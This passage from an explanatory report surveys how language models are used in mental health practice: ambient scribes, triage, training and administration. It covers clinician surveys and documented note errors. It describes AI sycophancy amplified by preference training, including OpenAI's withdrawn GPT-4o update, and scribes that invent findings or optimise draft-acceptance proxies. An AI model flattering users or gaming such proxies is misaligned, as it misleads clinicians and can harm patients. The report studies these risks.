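# Language models in mental health work beyond therapy chatbots: where they are used and what can go wrong

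## The uses, the technology and three kinds of risk

A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text in response to what a person types or says. Research on these models in mental health care grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of it has concerned therapy chatbots, which talk with a distressed person as a form of treatment, but clinicians also use language models for more routine work. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, Johnson, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a convenience sample of 278 professionals about twelve tasks, including transcribing sessions, preparing administrative documents, running triage questionnaires and practising skills. They found that 43.5% said they used AI every day for at least one administrative or support task.

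Published evidence on this work is thin. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature up to March 2026 and found 66 studies of general-purpose models. Twenty-nine tested screening or diagnosis, and six dealt with documentation and monitoring. More than half of the 66 used invented cases or simulations, and only seven collected their data live. The review excluded products that developers had specialised for clinical work, so the count misses some commercial note-writing tools.

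### Five uses, and who can correct the output

A patient using a therapy chatbot reads each reply immediately, before any clinician has seen it, and is the only person present who could correct a bad one. Five other uses change this arrangement to different degrees.

In documentation, an ambient scribe records and transcribes the consultation, then uses a language model to draft a note. The clinician, who was in the room, is the first to review the draft and can change anything in it before signing it into the record.

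Intake and triage usually happen before any clinician has met the patient. Software asks a newly referred person about symptoms and risk, then passes the answers to triage staff, who decide how urgent the need is and which service should see the person. If the software garbles an answer, those staff have no memory of a conversation to check it against and have to ask the person again.

In training, a model plays a patient so that a student can practise an interview or a crisis call. No real patient sees the model's output. However, the student is poorly placed to judge whether the simulated patient behaves as a real one would, so correcting errors depends on a supervisor reviewing the transcripts.

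Administration covers letters, forms, summaries and other paperwork. The staff member who asked for a letter usually knows what it should contain and can correct mistakes before it goes out, while a recipient such as a school or housing office usually doesn't know enough to spot them.

Patients also consult general-purpose chat assistants on their own. These products, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, were not designed for mental health care. This use is the closest to a therapy chatbot because the patient is the only reader, and a treating clinician learns of the exchange only if the patient mentions it.

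### How a language model produces text

A language model writes by repeated prediction. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model's predictions are close to random at first. Training gradually adjusts its parameters, a very large set of numbers, over millions of sentences until likelier continuations get higher probabilities. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers.

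Predicting the next word does not involve checking whether the sentence is true. In psychiatric notes, "patient appears well" is often followed by "groomed", so a model drafting a note from an audio recording can add that word even if nobody on the recording mentioned the patient's clothes or hair.

A model with only this first training, called pre-training, continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then it has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine measures of whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

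Human approval usually enters through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard idealised result of such training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

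Here β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a patient writes that her antidepressant is poison, and before this training the model is as likely to agree as to correct her. If the raters' preferences give agreement one more point of reward than correction, and β is 1, agreement becomes about 2.7 times as likely as correction, so the model agrees 73% of the time instead of 50%. If the earlier model almost never endorsed the false belief, the same extra reward changes little, because multiplying a tiny probability by about 2.7 still leaves it small.

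OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025. An update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. People who tried it before release had liked it, and OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a specific test for flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout was complete.

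Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two behaviours with separate origins. Models defer to claims in a user's question from pre-training onwards, while their tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects mostly arises in later stages. A psychologist who includes her suspected diagnosis in a question would encounter the first behaviour, and a patient who disputes an answer would encounter the second. Both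 teams studied models of three to eight billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards, so the split may look different in the products that clinics use. Still, the findings suggest that a developer who fixes only preference training will leave part of the problem in place.

### Alignment risk and ordinary error

An AI scribe might write that a patient has started her lithium when she told her psychiatrist she had stopped it. This is an ordinary error, in that everyone involved, including the developer, wants the right word. Better speech recognition makes such errors rarer. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (Togunwa and Platt, 2026) reports that notes from earlier speech-recognition systems had 7 to 10% of their words wrong.

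Alignment risk is the risk that a system reliably produces what its makers trained or tuned it to produce, but that this differs from what the patient or clinician needs. Such a gap could open in the note-writing tool developed by Talkspace, an American online therapy company. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff compared the tool's draft notes with the notes therapists finally submitted, and kept revising the model's instructions until the two were consistently more than 90% alike on average. A draft that captured the session well would score highly on this measure, but so would a bland draft that a tired therapist saw no reason to change.

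Better technology tends to reduce ordinary errors, but it may do nothing for an alignment failure, or make it worse, since a more capable system can pursue the wrong goal more consistently. Readers often can't tell from a single note which of the two has happened. If one draft omits a patient's passing remark about saving up pills, the model may have missed it. It is an alignment failure if drafts omit such remarks week after week because the makers tuned the tool to write the short notes that therapists preferred in testing.

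Writers on AI safety often use "misaligned" in a broader sense. In a passage quoted by the security association ASIS International, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls systems misaligned when their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, and links this to people losing control of them. A note-writing tool can fail in the narrower sense without having goals of its own if someone chose a poor measure of note quality.

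### Sycophancy, automation bias and record drift

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or accommodate its user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest. In a hypothetical case, a psychologist tells a general chat assistant that a new patient has had three weeks of very little sleep, reckless spending and quarrels with everyone, and that it looks like borderline personality disorder to her. The assistant agrees, lists the features that fit, and never mentions possible mania. Because it would also have agreed if she had suggested mania, its agreement makes her more confident without giving her any new information.

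Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output, and to miss its errors and omissions, when they are supposed to be checking it. The weakness is in the human reader, so it can do harm even when the model has no bias towards pleasing anyone. For example, a community nurse might be checking draft notes at the end of a day with nine appointments. One patient mentioned that he had given his tools away to a neighbour, which can be a warning sign of suicide. His draft note is fluent and every sentence in it is correct, but it leaves out the tools. She reads it through, doesn't notice the omission and signs the note.

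Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, argue that an AI scribe changes the clinician's task from writing the necessary words to noticing when they are missing, and that omissions in fluent text may be harder to spot than false statements. They base this on research into automation in other settings and acknowledge that nobody has tested it in psychiatric documentation.

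Record drift is a gradual or systematic shift in clinical records caused by the writing tool rather than by changes in the patients. Suppose a clinic's therapists used to write things like "cried when she talked about her son", but after the clinic adopts an AI scribe, the notes contain phrases like "patient expressed sadness regarding family stressors". Each note is defensible by itself, but a researcher who searched the files for crying would wrongly conclude that patients had stopped crying. Togunwa and Platt write that a scribe's errors may be more uniform from one visit to the next than a clinician's and less conspicuous on the page, which is a reason to expect such effects to go unnoticed.

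Drift can also be an improvement. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) found more neuropsychiatric symptoms in notes from visits with an AI scribe than in notes from other visits, and the fuller notes may well be more accurate. But anyone comparing this year's records with last year's still needs to know that the tool changed in between.

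The three problems call for different kinds of study, which may be part of why services have been slow to measure them. Researchers can test a model for sycophancy without involving patients or clinicians. Detecting automation bias requires planting errors in drafts, or comparing drafts with recordings, to see which errors reviewers catch. Detecting record drift requires comparing large numbers of notes from before and after a tool was introduced, or from clinicians with and without it.

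### Who reads a mental health record

The harm from a wrong or missing sentence in a patient's record depends on who relies on it. Under New York's rules, psychologists commit unprofessional conduct if they fail to keep a record that accurately reflects a patient's evaluation and treatment. The New York State Education Department's guideline lists the record's purposes: helping the psychologist remember and continue the therapy, informing other professionals, supporting insurance claims, and providing information for legal proceedings and for the patient's own use. The American Psychological Association's *Record Keeping Guidelines* describe adequate records as a general requirement for payment by insurers and other third parties.

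Patients now read their clinical notes more regularly. Since 2021, a US law, the 21st Century Cures Act, has given them direct access to the notes as soon as they enter the record. Roth and Ayers also count the clinician who writes the note as a reader, because psychiatrists often work out what they think about a case by writing about it.

Under US privacy law, patients have no right of access to a therapist's private notes on the conversation in a session if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record, according to the US health department (HHS). Ambient scribes draft the diagnosis, symptoms and treatment plan, which belong to the ordinary medical record.

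These readers may use the same sentence in quite different ways. If a note includes "patient reports improved mood", a colleague covering for a holiday will continue the current plan. An insurer may see grounds to stop paying for weekly sessions, and a lawyer in a custody case may quote it to show that the mother has recovered. The patient, who said that she had had one good afternoon, may wonder whether anyone was listening. Hospitals also feed notes into quality dashboards and programs that estimate patients' risk, so a distortion can spread to places where nobody remembers the appointment.

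### Three questions for every case

The uses of language models in mental health care differ too much for a single verdict to be very helpful, but three questions apply to all of them.

1. What did people tune or judge the system on?
2. Would the person checking it notice a failure?
3. Who comes to harm if nobody does?

Common answers to the first question are minutes saved, users' ratings, and the share of drafts that clinicians accept. If it is easy to imagine a worse output that would earn the same score, as with the bland draft note, good results on that measure are weak evidence of quality.

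The second depends on what the checker knows and how much time she has. A psychiatrist who reviews a draft five minutes after the session can compare it with her memory, but she has much less to go on if she reviews Monday's draft on Friday evening. A triage worker has no such memory to check against. A patient alone with a chat assistant may be relying on it because he can't judge the answer himself.

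With the third kind of risk, the harm often reaches someone who never saw the model's output. If a student practises on simulated patients that open up too readily, the person harmed is the first silent, frightened caller she meets on a crisis line, rather than the student herself.

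## What surveys of psychologists and psychiatrists report

More than half of American psychologists have used AI tools in their work, but far fewer use them regularly. The American Psychological Association, the main professional body for US psychologists, asks about AI in its yearly Practitioner Pulse Survey. In September 2025, 1,742 licensed psychologists who were treating patients took part. Of these, 56% had used an AI tool for work at least once in the past year, up from 29% in 2024. Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* reports that 29% used AI at least once a month, up from 11%, and 8% used it daily. So nearly half of those who had used AI did so less than once a month, and some may have tried it only once.

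Most of the reported work was writing. Among psychologists who used AI, about 52% used it for emails and other writing, 33% to generate content, 32% to summarise articles or notes and 22% for dictation. Only 8% used it to support a diagnosis, and 5% to offer patients a chatbot. These percentages exclude psychologists who didn't use AI, so the 8% is four or five of every hundred surveyed. Vaile Wright, who directs the association's health care innovation office, listed similar uses in a report carried by KPBS (2025): emails, homework assignments, some report writing, and AI scribes. She thinks more efficient paperwork could reduce burnout and leave more time for patients.

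### Psychiatrists, and a corrected figure

The American Psychiatric Association is a separate body whose members are medical doctors. More than 2,000 of them, all practising in the United States or Canada, answered its survey between 10 January and 1 February 2026. The association has published two different sets of results. Its April 2026 press release, *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), gives 26% for clinical note-taking and 16% for administrative tasks. Its web page with the same date, *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), gives 20% and 12%.

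The figures differ because the association replaced its data on current practice with "the correct survey results" in June 2026, according to a note at the foot of the web page. The note gives no cause for the error, and the press release still has the old numbers. The lower figures are the ones to use.

The correction also casts doubt on the press release's claim that most psychiatrists do not use AI in their practice. The corrected data show that 40% have not used it, which suggests that a majority have at least tried it. The corrected infographic, the American Psychiatric Association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), now states that "many" psychiatrists are not currently using AI, although the introduction to the web page still has "most". It could still be true that most do not currently use AI if enough psychiatrists tried it and then stopped, but the published results don't include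 a figure for current use.

### Questions about cases and treatment

Professionals use these tools for more than paperwork. In October 2025 the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, a US credentialing organisation, and Adam Lockwood of Kent State University surveyed 528 people, most of them licensed psychologists. The Register's *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* covers 294 of them who had used AI for work in the previous six months. The most common use was getting answers to work-related questions (39.5%), followed by producing accessible explanations (35.0%), content for presentations (33.3%) and session or progress notes (31.6%). Fewer used AI for emails (24.5%) or to generate recommendations (21.1%).

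Vernmark and Andersson (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students*, analysed 1,077 responses to a national survey and found that the most common professional use of generative AI was looking up information, learning and checking facts.

In *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 766 professionals who provide psychotherapy in 30 countries, more than half of them in Germany. Of these, 418 had deliberately used a generative AI tool in their psychotherapy practice. Their most common use was help with treatment planning (41.9%). They also used it for administration (41.4%), session notes (30.6%), and reflective practice or supervision (32.5%), which would normally mean thinking through one's own work with a colleague. ChatGPT was the most common tool,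 and 84.7% of users had tried it.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the 8% who used AI for diagnosis in the Pulse Survey, but the questions were different. "Treatment planning" could mean asking for breathing exercises that suit panic disorder, or describing a patient and asking which therapy the patient should have. Blease and colleagues did not ask what clinicians typed in, how they used the answers or whether they checked them. Even asking for exercises goes beyond clerical work, and it exposes clinicians to sycophancy in a way that drafting a routine letter does not, because a therapist who asks whether her plan makes sense shows the assistant which answer she hopes for.

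Few employers have taken a position on such tools, and clinicians seem mostly to be working out the limits themselves. In the 30-country survey, 18.1% of respondents said that an employer or professional organisation had encouraged them to use the tools in the past year, and 8.2% said that one had forbidden it. Only 18.3% had received any professional training on AI in that time.

Treatment planning is the use of AI closest to clinical judgement, yet psychologists rated it among the more acceptable. In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists survey, 49.0% agreed at least somewhat that using AI to plan treatment is ethical, compared with 38.1% for session notes and 30.2% for reports. This may be because a psychologist can discuss a plan in general terms, whereas a note needs the patient's details and stays in the record.

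### How much the percentages can bear

Three of the surveys arrive at a figure of about 55%, which looks like agreement. However, they asked about different periods.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner Pulse Survey, September 2025 | 1,742 US psychologists | At least once in the past year | 56% |
| National Register of Health Service Psychologists, October 2025 | 528 people, mostly US psychologists | Any work use in the past six months | 56.9% |
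| American Psychiatric Association, early 2026 | Over 2,000 psychiatrists, US and Canada | Any use in practice | 40% had not used it |
| Vernmark and Andersson, early 2026 | 1,077 Swedish psychologists and students | Daily or weekly professional use | 30.5% |
| Blease and colleagues, early 2026 | 766 therapists in 30 countries | Deliberate use at any time | 54.6% |

The five surveys' similar totals come from different groups answering different questions, so they don't confirm one another. In any one group, more people would have used AI "ever" than "in the past six months". Daily use varies much more. It was 8% among the psychologists in the Pulse Survey and 43.5% for administrative or support tasks in the Australian survey by Johnson and colleagues. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between countries and professions, and some probably comes from who chose to answer.

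Large samples don't remove this problem. For its April 2026 survey on patients' use of chatbots, the American Psychological Association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 psychologists. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 1,242 responded, a completion rate of 6.3%. A random sample protects against bias only if the people who reply resemble those who don't. Blease and colleagues, who recruited through professional associations and mailing lists, warn that their survey may have attracted clinicians interested in AI and so overstated its use.

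Users in the National Register of Health Service Psychologists survey reported saving an average of 3.89 hours a week, which the organisation describes as close to half a day of work. But the median was 2.00 hours, so half of the users saved two hours or less. A few people with very large savings can produce this gap. Suppose ten psychologists save 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 5, 10 and 15 hours. Their average is 3.9 hours and their median is 2, but seven of them save two hours or less. The real answers were about as spread out as these, with a standard deviation of 4.81 hours. A clinic that expects each psychologist to save nearly four hours will probably overestimate the savings for most of them, although its estimate of the total could still be right for a large group.

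Respondents estimated these savings rather than timing them, and it's unclear how many subtracted the time they spent correcting the output. In the 30-country survey, 82.8% of users said that AI had reduced their workload, but this is also an impression, and "users" includes both clinicians who tried a tool once and those who use one daily.

The answers about privacy show a further weakness of self-report. In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists survey, 93 users said they wrote session or progress notes with AI. Only 39 users said they had entered protected health information, the term in US privacy law for identifiable patient data, and about seven were unsure. So at least 47 psychologists used AI for notes while saying they had entered no such information. Some may have removed every identifying detail first, while others may have left out only the patient's name and assumed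 this was enough, which it often isn't under US rules. The claim to have entered no protected information is even harder to support if the tool was an ambient scribe, because it records the patient speaking. Among the 39 who reported entering patient data, four said their tool did not comply with the privacy law and they had no contract with the vendor to protect the data.

### What professionals worry about, and what nobody asked them

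Data breaches were the most common concern in the Pulse Survey, reported by 67% of psychologists, followed by harm to society (64%), biased output (63%), a lack of testing (61%) and invented content (60%). The share who feared losing work to AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 38%. In a survey by the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, psychologists who had not used AI most often cited ethical concerns (71.3%), privacy (70.0%) and accuracy (69.1%) as reasons for not using it. Among psychiatrists, 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

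These worries are reasonable but cover only part of what can go wrong. Checking for invented content does little to catch omissions, and most people would take "biased output" to mean unfairness towards some group of patients rather than a tendency to agree with the user.

These surveys report no worries about automation bias, sycophancy in professionals' own tools or record drift. Neither does a smaller questionnaire whose answer options are public. In *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care*, Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues asked 62 US clinicians and trainees in 2024 to choose their concerns from inaccurate or invented results, hidden bias, accessibility for certain groups, personal job stability and "other". Inaccurate results came first, at 77%.

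The three risks have a low profile partly because respondents could only choose from the answers that survey designers thought to include. Their low profile doesn't show that clinicians are unaware of them. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) analyses 354 free-text comments from the 30-country survey. Several clinicians objected to AI's tendency to affirm whatever a user tells it. Others feared that routine use would erode their own clinical reasoning. This is closely related to automation bias, since a clinician who loses the skill of working out a case will also be worse at checking a machine's version of it. The question only invited "any comments", so it is unknown how many other respondents would have agreed.

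Professional associations have asked about sycophancy in the chatbots that patients use. In the American Psychological Association's April survey, 97% of psychologists said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) reports that nearly 46% of counsellors believe chatbots "may affirm dangerous sentiments". The surveys worded their questions differently and covered different professions, so the gap is weak evidence of which group is more alarmed. Many professionals do recognise the problem when the user is a patient, but neither association's published results cover the same tendency when the user is a psychologist asking ChatGPT about a case.

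In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists survey, 96.6% of AI users said they review or edit AI-generated content before official use. This was the closest question to one about automation bias. The result is reassuring about users' intentions, but a clinician who reads every draft and misses the same kind of omission each time would also answer yes.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital and its affiliated university. The 56 who regularly used generative AI for documentation said they checked, on average, 70% of its output line by line. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Of the 56, 36 had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had gone into the record.

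This was a small group doing general hospital work, so the 70% may not apply to psychologists. It does suggest that people who say they review the output can still leave much of it unchecked. Even these users could report only the errors they had noticed. Questionnaires are even less likely to detect record drift, because a clinician who sees mainly her own notes has little chance of spotting a change across a whole service.

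## Ambient scribes in psychiatry: what the note says and what the microphone heard

To see how errors get into an AI-written note, it is more useful to follow one consultation through the software than to read surveys. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026) describe each stage of QUIXXS, a smartphone app they tested on six simulated admission interviews at the Charité hospital in Berlin. One of the four authors works for the company developing the app.

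### From recording to signed note

The phone records only the sound of the conversation, so the recording already leaves out details such as the patient's clothes, posture and movements, whether he looks at the doctor, and whether he smells of alcohol.

Speech-recognition software then turns the recording into a transcript, which loses the volume and intonation of the patient's voice. The software also gets some words wrong. In Berlin the error rate averaged 9.44%, or about 250 errors in an interview of 2,700 words. Most such errors are harmless, but a few changed the clinical picture. One patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration, but the transcript got only three of the five letters right, which would suggest an impairment he didn't have. Another patient said her relationship had ended five to six months earlier. The transcript turned months into years, so the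 note lost the link between the break-up and the start of her depression.

Next, the app removes identifying details and divides the transcript into segments of about five minutes. A language model (GPT-4 in this study) extracts the medically relevant information from each segment, and the app joins the partial summaries. Anything the model leaves out at this stage can't appear in the note. In one interview, the draft covered the patient's medication changes but left out some of the context, such as that he had never had psychotherapy or been an inpatient.

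The app then fits the summary into a template, and this step can add information. One draft listed the antidepressant mirtazapine as a treatment for sleep problems. The doctor in the story had prescribed it for depression, and better sleep was a side benefit. A template also has fields for things that psychiatrists normally observe, even if the recording contains nothing to put in them. QUIXXS filled in findings about disorders of movement, which it could not detect, and many of these findings were wrong.

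Finally, the clinician reads the draft, edits it and signs it. She can add what the microphone missed if she remembers it and notices that it isn't in the draft. The recording may then be deleted. Alma, an American platform for therapists, told the health news site ClearHealthCosts that it automatically deletes the data behind a progress note once the note is final. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but a colleague who doubts a sentence six months later has no recording to check.

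### Three operations in one document

Roth and Ayers, both psychiatrists, argue that a scribe's note combines three operations. They classify these by comparing what each part of the note asserts with the evidence the tool had for it. The classification doesn't depend on how the software works internally. The clinician who signs the note can't tell whether the product wrote it in a single pass or used a separate model for each section.

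The first operation, narrative, reorganises what people said during the session into the history of present illness, the part of the note that tells the patient's story. Someone with the recording could check most of it. The main risks are omission, distortion and poor choice of words. For example, a psychiatrist may write "cluster B traits", a broad term for a group of personality difficulties, because the patient is still coming to terms with the diagnosis or because the diagnosis may change. If the draft has "borderline personality disorder" instead, the sentence looks ordinary and even more precise, and the substitution isn't marked. The transcript won't include the psychiatrist's reason for using the broader term, because she never explained it aloud.

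The second operation, observation, produces the mental status examination, the part of a psychiatric note that describes the patient's appearance, behaviour, speech, mood and thinking as the clinician observed them. In other branches of medicine, doctors often speak their findings aloud. A surgeon pressing on a patient's abdomen says "soft, nontender", and the scribe can write it down. A psychiatrist doesn't tell a patient during an interview that his face is expressionless and he hasn't washed, because that could damage the trust between them and change the behaviour she is trying to observe. The scribe therefore has to infer such findings from indirect evidence.

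The quality of that evidence depends on the finding. A transcript shows fairly well when a patient's thinking wanders off the point. A recording captures a flat or trembling voice, but most current tools analyse only the words. Neither the transcript nor the recording captures eye contact, movement or smell. Roth and Ayers's objection would hold even if the inferences were usually right, because this section of a note has always meant that a clinician looked at the patient. The reader can't tell which findings a clinician observed and which the software generated, and the exceptions to the usual pattern are often the cases that matter most.

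Similar errors occur in general medicine when a consultation includes no examination. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes. Two of them wrote up telephone consultations as though the doctor had examined the patient. In one call the doctor said he would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included a physical examination section describing the rash. Such errors are easy to prove when the consultation was by telephone, but in the note of an in-person psychiatric interview an invented finding looks the same as a real one, because the clinician could have observed it.

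The third operation is diagnostic reasoning, which produces the assessment and the treatment plan. Many tools take these from what the clinician tells the patient at the end of the visit. The scribe is mostly transcribing if the clinician explains her thinking in full, but if she says only "let's keep things as they are and see you in a month", the software may supply the missing reasons. Roth and Ayers imagine a patient who describes mood swings. Bipolar disorder is a reasonable suggestion based on that one conversation, but a psychiatrist who has known the patient for years might see a long-standing difficulty in regulating emotion, or the effects of drug use.

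Their main worry about this third operation is that the psychiatrist may see a finished assessment before she has worked out her own by writing it. She then starts from the software's version and looks for reasons to change it. A scribe's suggestion is also harder to recognize as an outside opinion than a diagnosis suggested in a pop-up, because it appears where her own assessment would have been.

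### How one wrong observation reaches the treatment plan

The three operations can also compound one another's errors. Roth and Ayers describe a patient with worsening depression whose physical signs a psychiatrist would have seen. Suppose she sits almost motionless and takes a long time to reach for a glass of water. Psychiatrists call this slowing psychomotor retardation, and it can be a sign of severe depression.

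The patient's answers are slow but coherent, and in the transcript they look like anyone else's. The template has a field for psychomotor activity, and the software enters "normal psychomotor activity", which usually goes with coherent answers. It then drafts an assessment of depression suitable for outpatient treatment, which would be sensible if the patient moved normally. When the psychiatrist reads the note, the observation and the plan seem to confirm each other, although both came from the same transcript and neither was based on what the psychiatrist saw. If the psychiatrist signs the note, a colleague who meets the patient a month later may mistake the same slowness for a new decline.

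The psychiatrist was in the room and may well correct the field at once. The example is hypothetical and the effect untested, but Roth and Ayers's point about the software is harder to dispute. Catching the error requires comparing the draft with what the psychiatrist saw, and the tool never had that information. A better language model working from the same transcript would lack it too.

### "Denies", "does not endorse" and nothing at all

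Small differences in wording matter most in notes about suicide. "Patient denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked about suicidal thoughts and the patient said no. "Patient does not endorse suicidal ideation" means only that the patient reported none and the clinician considered the risk, whether or not she asked. According to Roth and Ayers, a psychiatrist may choose the second phrase deliberately, for example when she has already assessed safety by other means and a direct question isn't the priority that day. They add that this flexibility doesn't excuse failing to ask when safety is the main concern.

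If nobody mentioned suicide in the session, a scribe working from the transcript will probably leave the subject out. The draft is then accurate about the conversation. Leaving the subject out also has some advantage over writing that the patient "does not endorse" suicidal thoughts, because a later reader of that phrase can't tell whether anyone asked. But if the clinician considered the risk without mentioning it, the note won't show her judgement unless she adds it.

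*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains why omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A clinician can find and delete a false statement by reading the note, such as "history of cocaine use" for a patient who has never used it. But to notice that the note omits his remark about stopping his tablets, she has to reconstruct the conversation from memory, which is part of the work the scribe was supposed to save her.

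Omissions also seem to be common, though estimates vary. In the largest sentence-by-sentence check, run by researchers with ties to a scribe vendor, 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes and found that the notes had left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Fox and colleagues make clear that these are percentages of different things, although people often quote them as if omissions were more than twice as frequent. A transcript usually has many more sentences than a note, so the gap in absolute numbers may be larger still. In other audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54 to 86% of all errors. In their own audit the share was 23%, partly because their strict rules for counting errors favoured those that a reviewer could verify from the text.

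Scribes may be especially likely to miss details about mental health. Supply Ontario, a Canadian procurement agency, tested scribes from companies that wanted to sell to the province's doctors, using recordings of two simulated consultations. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 17 of the 20 products the agency approved missed key details of the patients' mental health problems in at least one test, and six did so in both. Nine invented content, such as anxiety or a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned. The tests took place before the agency's purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so newer versions may do better. But the companies produced their notes unobserved and could have run the recordings several times, so the results may also overstate how well the products worked. Accuracy counted for only 4% of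 a bidder's score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, so a poor note did little to hurt a company's bid.

### Errors that users have reported

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied AI transcription tools in social work, where practitioners write about suicide, abuse and family conflict in records that courts may use. In a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the institute's Oliver Bruff said the research consisted of 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools, and the rest with managers and technical experts. The research involved 17 local authorities, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026).

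One social worker found a draft that said a person had suicidal thoughts, though nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. She removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Others found wrong names, or remarks about pets and the weather in place of the parents' fights that were distressing a child. One called the tool's language about children in her care "horrific". No interviewee believed their own records still contained errors, but some said they had seen apparent AI errors in their colleagues' work. If both impressions are common, some people are missing their own errors. Checking ranged from a two-minute read to line-by-line correction that used up all the time the tool had saved.

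Psychotherapists have reported similar fabrications. ClearHealthCosts obtained a transcript of an internal forum where therapists discussed Note Assist, a tool that Alma offers using software from Upheal. One therapist said a draft gave a client a false history of childhood sexual abuse and a medical condition the client had never had. Another said a draft portrayed a client as a child abuser, and a third said the tool kept adding substance abuse and suicidal problems. Alma and Upheal replied that the fault had occurred in early December 2024, affected one section of about 1% of all the notes the tool had ever produced, and took less than two business days to fix. Since the fault was limited to early December, the share of notes affected at that time must have been well above 1%. The figure also excludes any errors outside that incident.

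The largest collection of reports comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50,123 outpatient visits in which 470 physicians used a scribe made by Abridge. Physicians could comment on each note in the app, and did so for 467 visits. Among the safety-related comments, the largest group, 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong doses and misspelled drug names. Other physicians complained that the draft had left out discussions of surgery, mixed up who said what, or listed conditions the patient didn't have.

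The 467 comments amount to 0.93% of visits, but this is not an error rate. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented, and one submitted 151 comments. Doctors can also correct a draft without reporting the error. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signals that safety problems exist and draw no conclusion about how often they occur.

None of these sources gives an error rate for psychotherapy notes. The closest 2026 study, from Berlin, covers psychiatric interviews. The researchers broke each report into yes-or-no items, such as whether the patient used nicotine or had visual hallucinations, and checked them against the audio recordings. The human interviewers' reports were right on 94% of items and the app's on 78%. The app missed an average of 33.5 items per interview and the humans 6.3. The app also included more unsupported items (13.2 against 7.0), but with six interviews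 that difference could be due to chance. It recorded family history perfectly but was right on only 74% of items about symptoms and mental state, compared with 96% for the humans.

That study is small, its patients were played by psychiatric staff and lay volunteers, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. The study also judged notes against the recording alone. If an interviewer correctly noted that a patient was fidgeting, but the recording contained no sign of it, the method would count this against her. The human advantage on mental state may therefore be even larger than the reported figures.

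The error rate measured in psychotherapy notes can depend more on what counts as an error than on the tool, so a vendor could truthfully advertise very different rates for the same notes. Fox and colleagues used language models to search for errors and to judge them. When told to reject any finding they could reasonably dispute, the judges confirmed at least one error in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, one of the same models found errors in 96.5%.

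### Time, attention and the quality of human notes

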